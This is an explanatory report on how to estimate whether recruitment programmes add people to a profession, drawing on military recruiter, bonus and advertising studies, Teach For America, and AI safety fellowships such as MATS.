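# Do recruitment programmes add people to a profession? Evidence from the military, Teach For America and similar programmes, and its use for AI safety

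## What counts as an added recruit

Many professions recruit through special programmes as well as ordinary hiring. Armed forces advertise and pay signing bonuses, non-profits place graduates in schools that struggle to find teachers, and governments pay for students' training in return for years of service. Fellowships and courses now recruit people into AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Funders of such programmes usually want to know whether the profession ends up with more people than it would otherwise have had.

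The figure usually available is a placement rate, the share of a programme's alumni who work in the field. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, stated in a call for applications that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Teach For America (TFA) is a two-year scheme that places graduates as teachers in low-income schools, and its *Alumni Social Impact Report* (2009) put nearly two-thirds of alumni in the field of education. Both figures may well be right, but neither shows how many of those people would be in the field anyway. People who apply for an AI safety fellowship tend to be interested in AI safety already. A programme that picked only applicants who were certain to enter the field could report a placement rate of 100% even if it taught them nothing.

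### The arithmetic

A programme's effect on a group of people is the share who are in the profession at a given date minus the share who would have been in it at that date without the programme. Researchers can't observe the second share, so they have to estimate it, and a study of a recruitment programme can be no more reliable than that estimate.

Take an invented programme with 100 participants. Two years after it ends, 80 of them work in the profession. Suppose that without the programme 60 of the same 100 would have been working in it by then. The programme has produced 20 additional entrants, meaning people who are in the profession at a stated date and would not have been there without the programme. The other 60 are non-additional entrants: the programme counts them as its recruits, but they would have entered by that date anyway. In general, for N participants,

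$$A(t) = N \times [p_1(t) - p_0(t)]$$

where A(t) is the number of additional entrants at date t, p₁ is the share in the profession with the programme and p₀ the share without it. Here that is 100 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 20. The placement rate of 80% sets a ceiling on the answer and does little else, since it would be the same if p₀ were zero and all 80 were additional, or if p₀ were 0.80 and none were. The true number can even fall below zero. Some participants may discover during the programme that they dislike the work, and leave a field they would otherwise have joined. The subtraction counts each of them as minus one, so A(t) is strictly a net figure.

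A placement count also combines people whom the programme affected in different ways. Economists who study the military have long had to separate these groups, because a service may pay the same kind of bonus for several purposes. *Determining Optimal Types of Incentives*, a National Academies chapter on enlistment incentives, lists purposes that include raising total enlistments, directing recruits into hard-to-fill jobs and getting them to report for duty sooner. The chapter uses the term "economic rent" for bonus money that goes to people who would have enlisted without it.

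The 80 people in the example might divide into four groups. Twelve would never have entered the profession without the programme, so they are new entrants in the full sense. Eight would have entered about three years later, so the programme brought their entry forward. Another 25 would have worked in the profession anyway, but for a different employer, which is redirection. The remaining 35 would have held much the same job. Displacement can occur with any of these groups because it affects people outside the programme. If five of the 20 additional entrants took posts that other suitable people would have filled, and those people went into other work, the profession has gained 15 people.

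Real cases of each are easy to find but hard to count. Gary Rubinstein joined TFA in 1991 and has since taught mathematics for 28 years. In *Why Am I Going To The TFA 35th Anniversary Alumni Summit?*, Rubinstein (2026) thinks it unlikely that he would have taken up teaching without TFA. He files other posts on the same blog under "tfa rants", so he is probably not saying this to flatter the organisation. But this is a self-reported counterfactual, a participant's own account of what they would have done otherwise, and he is recalling a decision he made 35 years ago. TFA's chief executive, Aneesh Sohoni, told Hess (2026), in *Teach For America's New CEO*, that his time as a TFA teacher is why he is still in education. His answer is about why he stayed, so it doesn't show whether he would have entered education without TFA.

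Marine Corps recruits often sign up months before they report for training and wait in the Delayed Entry Program. According to Baldor (2025), in *U.S. military spent $6 billion in the past 3 years*, the Marines had to draw heavily on that pool to meet their 2022 target. This is an example of earlier entry, because each recruit they took early added to that year's total and left one fewer for the next. Baldor also describes redirection, in which the Army and the Marine Corps use bonuses to draw troops into some combat, armour and artillery jobs. Displacement may occur in Teach For America because, according to one of its recruitment flyers, schools hire its teachers for open positions "just like any other teacher". Some of those positions might otherwise have stood empty for a year, but others may have had a second candidate.

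One cohort can include several of these groups. MATS asked scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done that winter instead, and let them give more than one answer. Independent research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) without a mentor was mentioned by 24%, and a non-alignment job at a technology company by 21%. Those who mentioned alignment research were apparently headed for the field already, while those who mentioned a technology job perhaps were not.

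### Where the boundary lies, and when one counts

The size of the effect depends on how "the profession" is defined. Suppose a single employer sponsors the invented programme. After two years, 60 participants work there, compared with 15 who would have without the programme. The employer has gained 45 people, of whom 20 are additional entrants to the profession and 25 would have worked for other employers in it. Suppose also that the whole profession would have had 1,000 members without the programme, and that nobody leaves between the second year and the fifth.

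| Count | With the programme | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme's own alumni in the profession, year 2 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Participants at the sponsoring employer, year 2 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Participants in the profession, year 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Participants in the profession, year 5 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Everyone in the profession, year 2 | 1,015 | 1,000 | 15 |

Each row correctly answers a different question. The sponsoring employer may be satisfied with 45. A foundation that wants to increase the total number of people entering the profession (market expansion) should care about the last row, which allows for displacement. The example omits the vacancies left by the 25 people who changed employer. If people from outside the profession fill them, the total rises further. By the fifth year, the eight people who entered early would have joined without the programme,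 so the number of additional entrants falls from 20 to 12 even though nobody has left. Those eight still each gave the profession about three years of work that it would not otherwise have had, which may be worth paying for in a field that is short of time.

The share of TFA alumni who count as still contributing depends heavily on which activities are included. In Education Week (2000), TFA put 40% of its alumni outside education, but 70% of those said their full-time jobs related in some way to education or to low-income communities. Counting only alumni in education gives 60%, and adding those with related jobs gives 88%. The 2009 report gave 93% for alumni who supported the mission through their careers, donations, volunteering or graduate study. A broader definition need not mean a larger effect, because p₀ rises too. Graduates who apply to teach in poor districts would quite likely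 have volunteered or given money anyway.

Military recruiting figures also depend on when a recruit is counted. The Air Force announced in April 2026 that it had met its fiscal-year goal five months early, crediting recruits already waiting in the Delayed Entry Program. It later lowered the goal from 32,750 airmen to 31,950 to fit retention and the supply of training dates (Stassis, 2026, *Air, Space forces hit recruitment goals, set higher 2027 targets*). The Marine Corps had signed more than half of its fiscal 2027 recruits before that year began (Stassis, 2026, *Marine Corps meets 2026 goal with over 31,000 new recruits*). Whether a service met its goal can even depend on which event is counted. *Navy exceeds recruiting goal with over 45,000 new sailors* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy beat its fiscal 2024 target of 40,600 by 378, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*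 reports that it brought in 35,804 people, 88% of the same target. Presumably the higher figure is for signed contracts and the lower one is for people who had started.

### The programmes

Congress sets the size of each US armed force, and each service's recruiting goal for the year is that size minus the enlisted people it expects to keep. This goal works partly as a cap. The Army met its active-duty target for fiscal 2026 four months early, according to Military Times' *Army meets Reserve, Special Forces recruiting goals for first time* (2026), yet the Congressional Research Service puts its total for the year at 61,529 against a goal of 61,500. In such a year, an extra volunteer may only take another volunteer's place. The Army had far more room in fiscal 2023, when it had 50,181 recruits against a goal of 65,500, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's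 *Defense Primer*.

The services employ recruiters, advertise and pay bonuses to meet their goals. *Military Recruiting* (2024), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts spending on recruitment and advertising in fiscal 2023 at about $1.9 billion, almost half of it by the Army. Baldor reports more than $6 billion in recruiting and retention bonuses over three years. Many studies of this spending look only at high-quality recruits, which the National Academies' *Determining Optimal Levels of Advertising and Recruiting Resources* defines as high-school graduates who score 50 or above on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, the enlistment aptitude test. Early researchers assumed that lower-scoring recruits were in unlimited supply, so they thought only the number of high-quality enlistments was worth explaining.

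TFA has recruited graduates since 1990, many of them without teacher training. It accepts about a quarter of its applicants and gives them five to seven weeks of preparation before they start (Results for America, *Teach For America*). They commit to two years. TFA has nearly 70,000 alumni, but its intake has varied widely. It placed about a quarter as many new teachers in 2022 as in its class of nearly 6,000 a decade earlier (Education Week, 2023). By 2025 its intake had recovered to more than 2,300 (ASU News, *ASU again among top contributors to Teach for America*, 2025). Better recruiting may not explain much of the recovery. *Just like during Great Recession-era job struggle, Gen Z graduates are pouring* (Burleigh, 2026) connects a 43% rise in TFA's new teachers with a poor job market for graduates, and a graduate who cannot find office work might have become a teacher without TFA.

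AI safety programmes are younger and much smaller. MATS counted 446 fellows in its first four years, and in 2026 it began to run three cohorts a year. Its fellows work for ten to twelve weeks under a mentor from an AI company or a research organisation. Those who start in January 2027 are offered a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing and a computing budget. Courses take less time and teach the field's main arguments and methods, often to people who are still studying or have a job. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that applicants far outnumber places. AI safety has no licence or register, so it is much less clear who works in the field than who serves in an army or even who works in teaching.

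### Some statistical terms

Since nobody can observe p₀, researchers estimate it from a comparison group of people who did not go through the programme but resemble those who did. Finding people who are similar enough is difficult. Comparing MATS fellows with all computer science graduates would mistake the interest in AI safety that made the fellows apply for an effect of the programme. Rejected applicants make a better comparison, though they still differ from the fellows in whatever led selectors to reject them.

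Random assignment removes this difficulty. A lottery decides which applicants receive an offer, so applicants with and without offers differ at the outset only by chance, and these differences are small when there are enough people. Any larger gap that appears later is the effect of the offer. Where nobody will agree to a lottery, researchers may use a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above an admission cut-off with those just below it.

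Such studies usually report results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other are in the profession, the effect is 20 percentage points. The same result is also a rise of one-third, because 20 is a third of 60, and it may be reported that way in a press release.

Military studies tend to report elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. In the National Academies' example, a recruiter elasticity of 0.4 means that 10% more recruiters bring in 4% more high-quality enlistments. If a service has 1,000 recruiters who sign 10,000 such people a year, an average of ten each, then hiring 100 more recruiters raises enlistments by 400. Each new recruiter adds four people, which is 0.4 times the average, however many they personally sign. Some of the four an Army recruiter adds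 might otherwise have joined the Navy, so the number added again depends on whether we are counting additions to the Army or to the whole military.

The average recruit and the marginal recruit can differ in the same way. Marginal recruits are those who join when a programme or bonus grows slightly. If a fellowship expands from 40 places to 50, they are the ten people it would otherwise have turned away. The strongest of the first 40 may do the most valuable work, but they may also have been the most likely to enter the field anyway. The last ten could be weaker researchers who depended more on the fellowship. The strongest applicants could also be the ones who depended on it most, for example if they were physicists who had never thought of working on AI. A funder deciding whether to pay for the ten extra places needs an estimate for the marginal recruits, while one deciding whether to close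 the fellowship needs the average over all 50.

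## Recruiters, quotas and what an enlistment count measures

An enlistment count measures how many people a service signed up, and the number willing to join may be much larger. The difference depends partly on recruiters, who choose which schools to visit, how long to spend on each prospect and when to stop for the month. For example, a recruiter with a target of two people a month may already have signed two when a new bonus persuades a third to walk in. If the recruiter asks that person to come back next month, this month's count stays at two even though the bonus changed someone's mind.

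Early studies of enlistment left out recruiters' behaviour. In 1985 James Dertouzos, of the research organisation RAND, argued that even a walk-in takes time to process, so signing one kind of recruit leaves less time for finding another. The National Academies trace the current generation of enlistment models to that argument and to *The Enlistment Bonus Experiment* (Polich, Dertouzos and Press, 1986). The 1986 study analysed a national trial of larger Army bonuses, which ran from July 1982 to June 1984. Recruiting was going unusually well at the time. The Army enlisted about 67,000 high-quality men in fiscal 1983, twice as many as in 1980. Because recruiters were meeting their quotas so easily, some observers doubted that a larger supply of willing people would raise enlistments at all.

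### How effort enters the count

In the model, the number of high-quality enlistments in an area (H) depends on market conditions, such as unemployment and civilian wages, and on what the service spends on recruiters, advertising and bonuses. It also depends on the number of lower-quality enlistments (L), because these use up recruiters' time, and on how much effort recruiters make (E). With X standing for market conditions and resources together, the equation is

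$$\log H = \lambda \log L + \beta X + \log E$$

Nobody records recruiters' effort directly, so Polich and colleagues define it, as E, by its results. E equals 1 in the starting period. A value of 0.9 means that recruiters sign 10% fewer high-quality people than they would have signed in the same market at their original effort. The coefficient λ, estimated at −0.31, measures the trade-off between high-quality and lower-quality recruits. Signing 10% fewer lower-quality recruits therefore lets recruiters sign about 3% more high-quality ones. At the Army's average numbers, recruiters gave up between three and four lower-quality recruits for each extra high-quality one.

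Effort in turn depends on how enlistments compare with the quotas for each kind of recruit, Q_H and Q_L:

$$\log E = \gamma_1 \log(H/Q_H) + \gamma_2 \log(L/Q_L)$$

Recruiters needed to meet their quotas to advance, but exceeding them by much risked a higher quota next time. Polich and colleagues estimate γ₁ at −0.28, with a standard error of about 0.05, which means that when high-quality enlistments rise by 10% relative to the quota, effort falls by nearly 3%. The estimate of γ₂ is close to zero, so the examples below leave it out.

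The 1983 records suggest that recruiters ease off gradually rather than stopping as soon as they reach the quota. In battalions (recruiting units each covering an area about the size of a state) that fell short of their high-quality quota, nearly 60% of recruiters missed their own targets and about 30% beat them. In battalions that beat the quota by 40% or more, about half of the recruiters still missed their targets and about 40% beat them.

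Putting the effort equation into the enlistment equation gives

$$\log H = \frac{\lambda \log L + \beta X - \gamma_1 \log Q_H}{1 - \gamma_1}$$

If the quota and the number of lower-quality recruits stay the same, the count rises by only 1/1.28, or 78%, of what it would have risen if recruiters had kept their effort constant. Polich and colleagues give 72% because they deduct the effort that would be lost if enlistments rose by the full 10%. Enlistments rise by less than 10%, so recruiters reduce their effort by less than Polich and colleagues assume.

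### Misreading a count in either direction

In a hypothetical area, recruiters sign 100 high-quality and 100 lower-quality people a month, with a high-quality quota of 100. A campaign then makes enough more people willing to enlist that the same effort would produce 110 high-quality recruits. On the 1986 estimates, recruiters reduce their effort by about 2% and sign 108. They may also use the easier market to sign more lower-quality people, who take less work to recruit. If lower-quality enlistments rise to 120, the high-quality count falls to 103. In a service that stops taking people once it reaches the quota, the high-quality count would stay at 100.

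An evaluator who saw a rise from 100 to 103 could fairly say that the campaign added few entrants that month, since the other seven people did not enlist. The small rise would not show that the campaign cannot persuade people, because with a quota of 110 and no change in lower-quality enlistments, the same campaign would have brought in all 110.

Now suppose the service raises the quota from 100 to 120 and at the same time runs an advertisement that persuades nobody. Recruiters work harder and sign 104. Those four are real recruits, and some may be additional entrants, but anyone comparing enlistments before and after would wrongly credit the advertisement with them. This mistake is easy to make because a service that needs more people has reason to raise quotas and buy advertising in the same year. Comparing areas doesn't prevent it if the areas with more advertising also had larger quota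 increases.

The size of the effort response is uncertain. Planners may set high quotas where they expect a good year, in which case quotas and enlistments would rise together even if recruiters worked no harder, and the model would overstate the effect of quotas. The model also assumes that effort responds in the same way above and below the quota. Polich and colleagues tested for a different response in battalions that were missing their quotas and did not find a statistically significant one. Daula and Smith (1985), whose work the National Academies describe, dropped the assumption and let the whole enlistment equation change when a battalion passed its quota. Polich and colleagues also warned that recruiters with a hopeless quota might become discouraged and do less.

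Later evidence supports that warning. Dertouzos and Garber, in *Human Resource Management and Army Recruiting* (2006), used records of individual recruiters from 1998 to 2000 and of recruiting stations from 2001 to mid-2003. Asch (2019), in *Navigating Current and Emerging Army Recruiting Challenges*, reports their finding that the target, which the Army calls a mission, explained more of the variation in recruiters' output than any other factor, including the quality of the local market. Higher missions raised output, but by less as they became harder to achieve.

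### What another recruiter adds

Most studies find that increasing the number of recruiters by 10% raises high-quality enlistments by about 5%. The table gives the 1986 estimate, then later ones collected by Warner in *The Effect of the Civilian Economy on Recruiting and Retention* and by Asch.

| Service | Years of data | Unit of data | Rise in high-quality enlistments from 10% more recruiters |
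|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1981–84 | Month and processing area | 6.0% |
| Army | 1989–97 | Month and state | 4.1% |
| Navy | 1989–97 | Month and state | 6.4% |
| Air Force | 1989–97 | Month and state | 4.8% |
| Marine Corps | 1989–97 | Month and state | 4.7% |
| Army | 2000–08 | Quarter and state | 5.7–6.3% |
| Navy | 2000–08 | Quarter and state | 2.2–4.1% |
| Army | 2012–15 | Month and recruiting company | 1.5–6.0% |

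The 1981–84 estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly 4% to 8%. Army recruiters in those years each signed about one high-quality recruit a month. Another recruiter making the usual effort would therefore have added around 0.6 a month, or about seven a year.

All these figures come from regressions that relate enlistments to the number of recruiters, adjusting for factors such as unemployment and pay. The services decided where to send recruiters, and if they sent more to places where recruiting was already good, the regressions would overstate the recruiters' effect. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing each area only with itself over time. The National Academies found that studies that did so tended to produce smaller estimates. In the older literature, the estimated rise in enlistments from a 10% increase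 in recruiters ranges from 0.9% for the Air Force to 16.5% for the Army. Both extremes come from data covering less than two years, and the high one, from Dertouzos in 1985, did not compare each area only with itself.

The answer also depends on whether the recruiter force is growing or shrinking. Simon and Warner (2007), studying the Army from 1996 to 2005, found that a 10% expansion raised high-quality enlistments by 4.7%, while a 10% cut lowered them by 6.2%. Warner attributes the difference to experience, since new recruiters have to learn the job and those who rotate out tend to be the most productive. The Army's force fell 22%, from 6,500 recruiters in 2002 to 5,100 in 2004, which by the study's estimate for cuts implies a loss of about 13% of high-quality enlistments. Warner overstates the fall as roughly 30% and so predicts an 18% loss.

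The wide range for 2012–15 has more to do with quotas. It comes from a RAND resource model in which an extra recruiter adds more if the Army raises its quotas as the force grows. The 1986 equations show why. If the Army adds 10% more recruiters and leaves the high-quality quota alone, each recruiter's share of the quota falls, and high-quality enlistments rise by 4.7%. If it also raises the quota by 10%, those enlistments rise by 6.9%. The effect of another recruiter therefore depends on what happens to the quota.

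The cost per extra recruit also varies. Warner reports that in 2000–08 the Army and the Navy each spent about $33,000 per additional high-quality recruit when they expanded their recruiter forces. RAND cites earlier estimates of $13,000 to $60,000, covering recruiters, military pay and advertising. Most of the underlying data are monthly or quarterly counts for one service, so some of these "additional" recruits may only have enlisted earlier than they otherwise would have, or joined that service instead of another.

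### What recruiters and counsellors work for

Recruiters also respond to prizes and deadlines. In *Do Incentives Matter*, Asch (1990) studied Navy recruiters from April to August 1986 under a plan that combined a reward for each enlistment with quotas and prizes. Recruiters generally signed more people as the date of a possible prize approached. But those with a strong record, who were more likely to win, signed fewer as the date approached, and winners signed markedly fewer right after winning. Judged by enlistments, a recruitment campaign that started after the prizes were awarded would therefore look worse than the same campaign a few months earlier.

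The companion report, *Navy Recruiter Productivity and the Freeman Plan* (Asch, 1990), used data from Chicago and found that recruiters did what the plan rewarded, which may not have been what the Navy wanted. Among other changes, it suggested widening the gap in points between high- and low-quality recruits. The Army had a similar problem. In a 2008 study that Asch later reviewed, Dertouzos and Garber found that a high-quality enlistment earned twice as many points as a lower-quality one but was three times as hard to get.

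The same study found that a change in management raised high-quality enlistments by about 8% overall between 1999 and 2001. Around fiscal 2000 the Army replaced recruiters' individual targets with targets for whole stations, and it did so in stages, so the study could compare the two systems. Station targets did better only when the task was moderately difficult, and individual targets did better when it was easy or very hard. An evaluator who did not know about the change could easily have attributed the 8% to the Army's advertising at the time.

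Deadlines affect who enlists as well as when. Asch and Heaton (2010), also in Asch's review, compared Army recruits who signed at the end of the recruiting month, when recruiters were under pressure to meet their quotas, with those who signed earlier. Obesity was 10% more common in the end-of-month group, and waivers of the entry rules 40% more common. To meet a quota, recruiters sign some people at the last moment whom they would have screened out two weeks earlier.

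By law, the services cannot pay recruiters by results. *Performance Based Incentives for Military Recruiters* (Arkes, Cunha and Myung, 2017) reports that many Navy recruiters, when asked about such a scheme, said they would accept a modest salary cut in return for a small bonus for each high-quality recruit. This suggests they thought they could find more people if they were paid to, although those in favour may have been the recruiters who already signed up the most people.

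Army guidance counsellors, who help recruits choose a job, can have a large effect on which jobs get filled. RAND's *The Role of the Job Counselor in the Military Enlistment Process* (Asch and Karoly, 1993) analyses counsellors together with the supply of recruits and the system that matches people to jobs. During the period it covers, counsellors earned points for steering people into priority occupations. By Asch's later account, five extra points for the counsellor raised enlistment in an occupation by 39%, while a cash bonus for the recruit raised it by 17%. One extra point raised it by 18%, about as much as the bonus, and cost the Army almost nothing.

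The counsellors' points also complicate the evidence on bonuses. Bonuses appeared to raise enlistment in the chosen occupations by 45%, but the estimate fell by about two-thirds when counsellors' effort was taken into account. (The review's text gives the lower figure as 10%, but the 17% in its chart fits a fall of two-thirds.) These percentages all measure how far bonuses redirected recruits between Army jobs.

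### Checking the target

Anyone evaluating a recruitment campaign should therefore ask what rewards recruiters could earn, and whether these changed during the campaign. Asch records that the Army abolished points and several production awards in fiscal 2011, brought back the Gold Recruiter Badge in 2017 and approved team awards in 2018. A before-and-after comparison that spans one of these dates combines the effect of the change in rewards with the effect of the campaign.

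The evaluator also needs to know whether the target limited how many people joined. The Army's total was probably a better guide to supply in fiscal 2023, when the service fell far short of its goal, than in fiscal 2026, when it barely met its goal. But targets can limit enlistment locally even during a national shortfall. In 1983 about 30% of recruiters in the battalions that missed their targets had beaten their own, and some of them may have reduced their effort. Quotas and enlistments by station and month are therefore much more useful than the national total.

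What an enlistment count measures also depends on the kind of recruit. Warner describes high-quality recruits as "supply-constrained", since the services want more of them than they can usually get. Lower-quality recruits are "demand-constrained". Only about 2% of those eligible join, and the services can usually find more when they want them. If lower-quality enlistments rise during a campaign, the most likely explanation is that the service decided to accept more. A count of suitable volunteers whom recruiters turned away or asked to wait would be a better measure of the campaign's effect, but apparently nobody keeps one.

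## What military advertising adds

A service can list the people each recruiter signed, but it has no such list for an advertisement. An advertisement may reach a 16-year-old who enlists two years later and never mentions it, or someone who was already planning to enlist. The services have often counted leads instead. In the Army's usage, a lead is someone who gets in touch after seeing an advertisement or receiving a mailing (Dertouzos and Garber, 2003, *Is Military Advertising Effective?*).

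The number of leads an advertisement produces is a poor guide to how many people it adds. If 50 people in a town already plan to enlist, and all send in a reply card because that is the easiest way to reach a recruiter, the advertisement produces 50 leads and 50 enlistments without adding anyone. In the early 1980s, a Navy trial of direct mail to magazine subscribers brought in 367 reply cards, and the Navy passed 177 of them to recruiters. But the subscribers who were sent the mailing enlisted at no higher a rate than a group who were not.

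Comparing advertising budgets with enlistments is also unreliable. According to Carroll (1987), in *DoD Advertising Mix Test*, a service may advertise more where recruiting is going well, to keep it that way, or where it is going badly, to improve it. Advertising would look more effective than it is in the first case and less effective in the second. The services also tended to change advertising and recruiter numbers together, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

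Seasonal patterns can also distort estimates of advertising's effect. In fiscal 1997 the services spent most on advertising early in the calendar year, when many potential recruits were still at school, and less than 40% as much in July as in January. When Dertouzos and Garber tested a standard model on data for 1993–97, they found that more advertising in a month was associated with significantly fewer enlistments that month. This was probably because spending was high when enlistments were low for other reasons, or because the model had the wrong form, rather than because advertising put recruits off.

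### Two experiments

One way to avoid these problems is to set advertising levels without regard to how recruiting is going. In research that began in 1978, the Navy did this for one year, varying both advertising and the number of recruiters across markets. *The Navy Enlistment Marketing Experiment* (Carroll, Rao and colleagues, 1985) reports that the number of recruiters had a significant effect on enlistments, which depended on how long the recruiters had been in the job. Some kinds of advertising raised enlistments, by widely differing amounts, and others did not.

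They also found that the Navy's marketing increased total military enlistments as well as the Navy's own. This is evidence of market expansion, but "marketing" here includes recruiters as well as advertising, so it is unclear whether advertising alone would have increased the total. The one-year test was also too short to show whether the extra people would have enlisted later anyway, or whether the advertisements influenced teenagers who were still too young to join. The Navy's commanders received frequent briefings on the research and responded by moving money between media, changing recruiters' incentives and focusing on contracts signed instead of people reporting for duty. Any of these changes made during the test year would have made the results harder to interpret.

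The Department of Defense ran another test, the Advertising Mix Test, from October 1983 to September 1984 to find out whether money was more effective in the four services' own campaigns or in a joint campaign for military service in general. Cost and the services' objections reduced the planned nine combinations of budgets to four. RAND helped choose 72 television markets and sorted them into groups with similar populations, enlistment rates, unemployment and interest in enlisting. *An Evaluation of Joint and Service-Specific Advertising Efficiency for Military Recruitment* (Kwinn and Davis, 2000) gives the planned budgets as the amount each combination would have cost nationwide.

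| Group of markets | Services' own advertising | Joint advertising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | $68 million | $16 million | $84 million |
| Green | $68 million | $4 million | $72 million |
| Red | $15 million | $40 million | $55 million |
| Blue | $15 million | $16 million | $31 million |

The Blue markets, which had the least advertising, produced as many applicants and enlistments as the control markets, and occasionally more. Carroll describes the advertising cut as about 40%, although it works out to 63% from the planned budgets. He concluded that the department could spend less without harming recruitment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense reviewed the findings in 1986 and decided to cut total advertising by 25% for fiscal years 1988 to 1991.

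There are several reasons to doubt this apparently strong evidence that much of the advertising added nobody. Young people in the Blue markets reported more contact with recruiters than those in the control markets. Recruiters in the Blue markets may have worked harder to make up for the missing advertisements, as the model of recruiter effort would predict. Carroll acknowledges that his analysis does not allow for changes in recruiters' behaviour and may therefore understate the effect of advertising.

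The effect may also have been too small for the test to detect. Dertouzos and Garber review a 1996 study of Navy advertising in which most of the elasticities lie between 0.02 and 0.04. With an elasticity of 0.04, cutting advertising by 63% would reduce enlistments by about 4%. With only 14 Blue markets, ordinary variation between them could easily hide a difference that small. But 4% of 100,000 enlistments is 4,000 people, which may well be worth paying for.

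The control group originally contained about 76% of men aged 17 to 21, but the Navy and the joint programme then cut their budgets in many of its markets, so the researchers kept only a subset with 16% of the young men. Carroll describes this subset as matched to the rest, while Kwinn and Davis say it lost most of its balance.

Dertouzos (1989), in *The Effects of Military Advertising*, drew a more encouraging conclusion from the same test, finding that the services generally gained enlistments from additional advertising and that one service's advertising also helped the others. The experiment gives weaker support to the findings about individual services, because every service kept its usual share of the services' combined budget within each group of markets. The test never raised Air Force advertising while holding Army advertising down, so estimates of their separate effects must depend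 largely on differences that the experimenters did not create.

Kwinn and Davis argue that both earlier analyses overlooked how well local recruiting organisations were run. They compared these organisations by how many recruits each obtained from its resources, and found 5 to 15 times as many efficient ones in the markets that favoured joint advertising. Joint advertising looked better than the services' own advertising before they adjusted for this difference, but worse afterwards. However, the adjustment could hide part of advertising's effect, because better advertising would itself help an organisation get more recruits from the same resources and so make it look efficient.

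### Thresholds, saturation and delay

The experiments compared a few levels of spending, but a service setting a budget wants to know how many enlistments the next million dollars would add. Many studies assume a constant elasticity, which means that a 10% increase in spending has the same percentage effect at any level of spending. Dertouzos and Garber think this is unrealistic. People may ignore an advertisement until they have seen it several times (a threshold), and after enough repetitions another showing may make no difference (saturation). Between these two points, each extra dollar adds many more enlistments, so a graph of enlistments against spending is shaped like a stretched S.

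Dertouzos (2009), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Military Advertising*, writes the curve as

$$\text{extra enlistments} = \frac{k}{1 + e^{\,5 - u \times \text{Ads}}}$$

where k is the largest number of enlistments that advertising can add and u sets how quickly spending approaches that limit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that k is 10,000 a year and u is 0.125 for every million dollars.

| Annual spending | Extra enlistments | Cost of each one added since the row above |
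|---|---|---|
| $0 | 67 | – |
| $20 million | 759 | $28,900 |
| $40 million | 5,000 | $4,700 |
| $60 million | 9,241 | $4,700 |
| $80 million | 9,933 | $28,900 |

(The 67 enlistments at zero spending are an artefact of the formula.) A service that first tried advertising with $20 million would spend nearly $29,000 per recruit and might reasonably stop, even though raising the budget from $20 million to $60 million would bring in more recruits at a much lower cost each. A recruitment campaign that fails at a small scale may therefore work at a larger one, though people who want a larger budget can claim this even when it is false.

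The data provide only a weak test of this claim, because the 5 in the formula is fixed in advance. Whatever the values of k and u, the curve starts at less than 1% of its maximum and rises slowly at first. The regression therefore estimates how much spending it takes to pass a threshold that is already built into the formula.

In the estimates for 2002–04, magazines and other national media reached half of their maximum effect at about 30% of the spending that television needed to reach half of its own, but their maximum was only about half as large. These estimates imply that the Army should have spent an annual budget of $12 million entirely on magazines and similar media, but most of a budget of around $60 million on television.

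How soon advertising affects enlistment also varies by medium. In Army data for July 1981 to June 1984, Dertouzos and Garber found that most of television's effect came in the same month or the next, while radio and magazines had a small effect at first that grew over the following two months. They suggest that a commercial may prompt someone already talking to a recruiter to sign. Some of those people would presumably have signed a little later anyway, so the commercial only made them enlist sooner. Models that cover only a few months count these people as additional recruits, and miss any younger viewers who enlist years later because of what they saw.

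Some of the results are hard to believe. Dertouzos and Garber estimate that a 5% increase in the Army's advertising budget might have raised high-quality enlistments by 5 to 8%. With the elasticities of 0.02 to 0.04 found for the Navy, the same increase would add 0.1 to 0.2%. When Dertouzos and Garber applied their detailed model to all four services in 1993–97, it gave no sensible results, so they used a simpler one that combined all media and services. They criticise a 2001 study by Warner, Simon and Payne for depending heavily on the form of its model, but concede that their own estimates for the 1990s have the same weakness.

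### What an extra recruit costs

Dertouzos's 2009 study used monthly records from individual Army recruiting stations and accounted for 46 factors, including quotas, unemployment and advertising. The Army bought most of its advertising nationally, so local differences in exposure came mainly from what people watched and read. This reduces the risk that the Army had directed its advertising to struggling areas, but it does not remove all bias, because areas where the programmes the Army advertised on are popular may also have more people inclined to enlist.

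The study estimates that about $60 million of annual advertising in 2002–03 added nearly 13,000 Army contracts, an increase of roughly 11%. This estimate appears to assume that the Army spread its spending evenly over the year. With the actual monthly spending pattern, the same model gives an increase of 6.7%, which would be about 8,000 contracts.

Those 13,000 contracts cost an average of about $4,600 each, but one more would have cost about $10,000 because the Army's television advertising was already close to saturation. The table compares this marginal cost with earlier ones, in dollars of the years shown.

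| Recruits counted | Years | Advertising | Recruiters | Bonuses or pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality men, Army | Early 1980s | $6,000 | $5,400 | $16,000 (bonuses) |
| Enlistments, four services | 1993–97 | $26,000 | $15,565 | Over $70,000 (pay) |
| The same, with twice the advertising | 1993–97 | Under $10,000 | – | – |
| Contracts of any quality, Army | 2002–03 | $10,000 | $15,000 | Over $90,000 (bonuses) |

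The advertising figures in the table all come from regressions rather than from either experiment, so they describe associations. The figure for twice the advertising is especially uncertain because it depends on the assumed curve. Dertouzos and Garber originally put it below $6,000, but it is just under $10,000 in the 2009 study.

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the early-1980s figures cover only high-quality men, while those for 2002–03 cover everyone who signed. Advertising prices also rose by 79% between 1986 and 1997, against 47% for consumer prices. At 1997 advertising prices, $6,000 in 1986 would be about $10,700, so higher prices explain only part of the increase to $26,000. Dertouzos and Garber attribute most of the increase to budgets so small that they left the services near the bottom of the curve.

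Within each row, advertising and recruiters have fairly similar costs per additional recruit. The difference was not statistically significant in the early 1980s, and recruiters were cheaper in the 1990s. Pay and bonuses cost much more in every period because they also go to many people who would have enlisted anyway.

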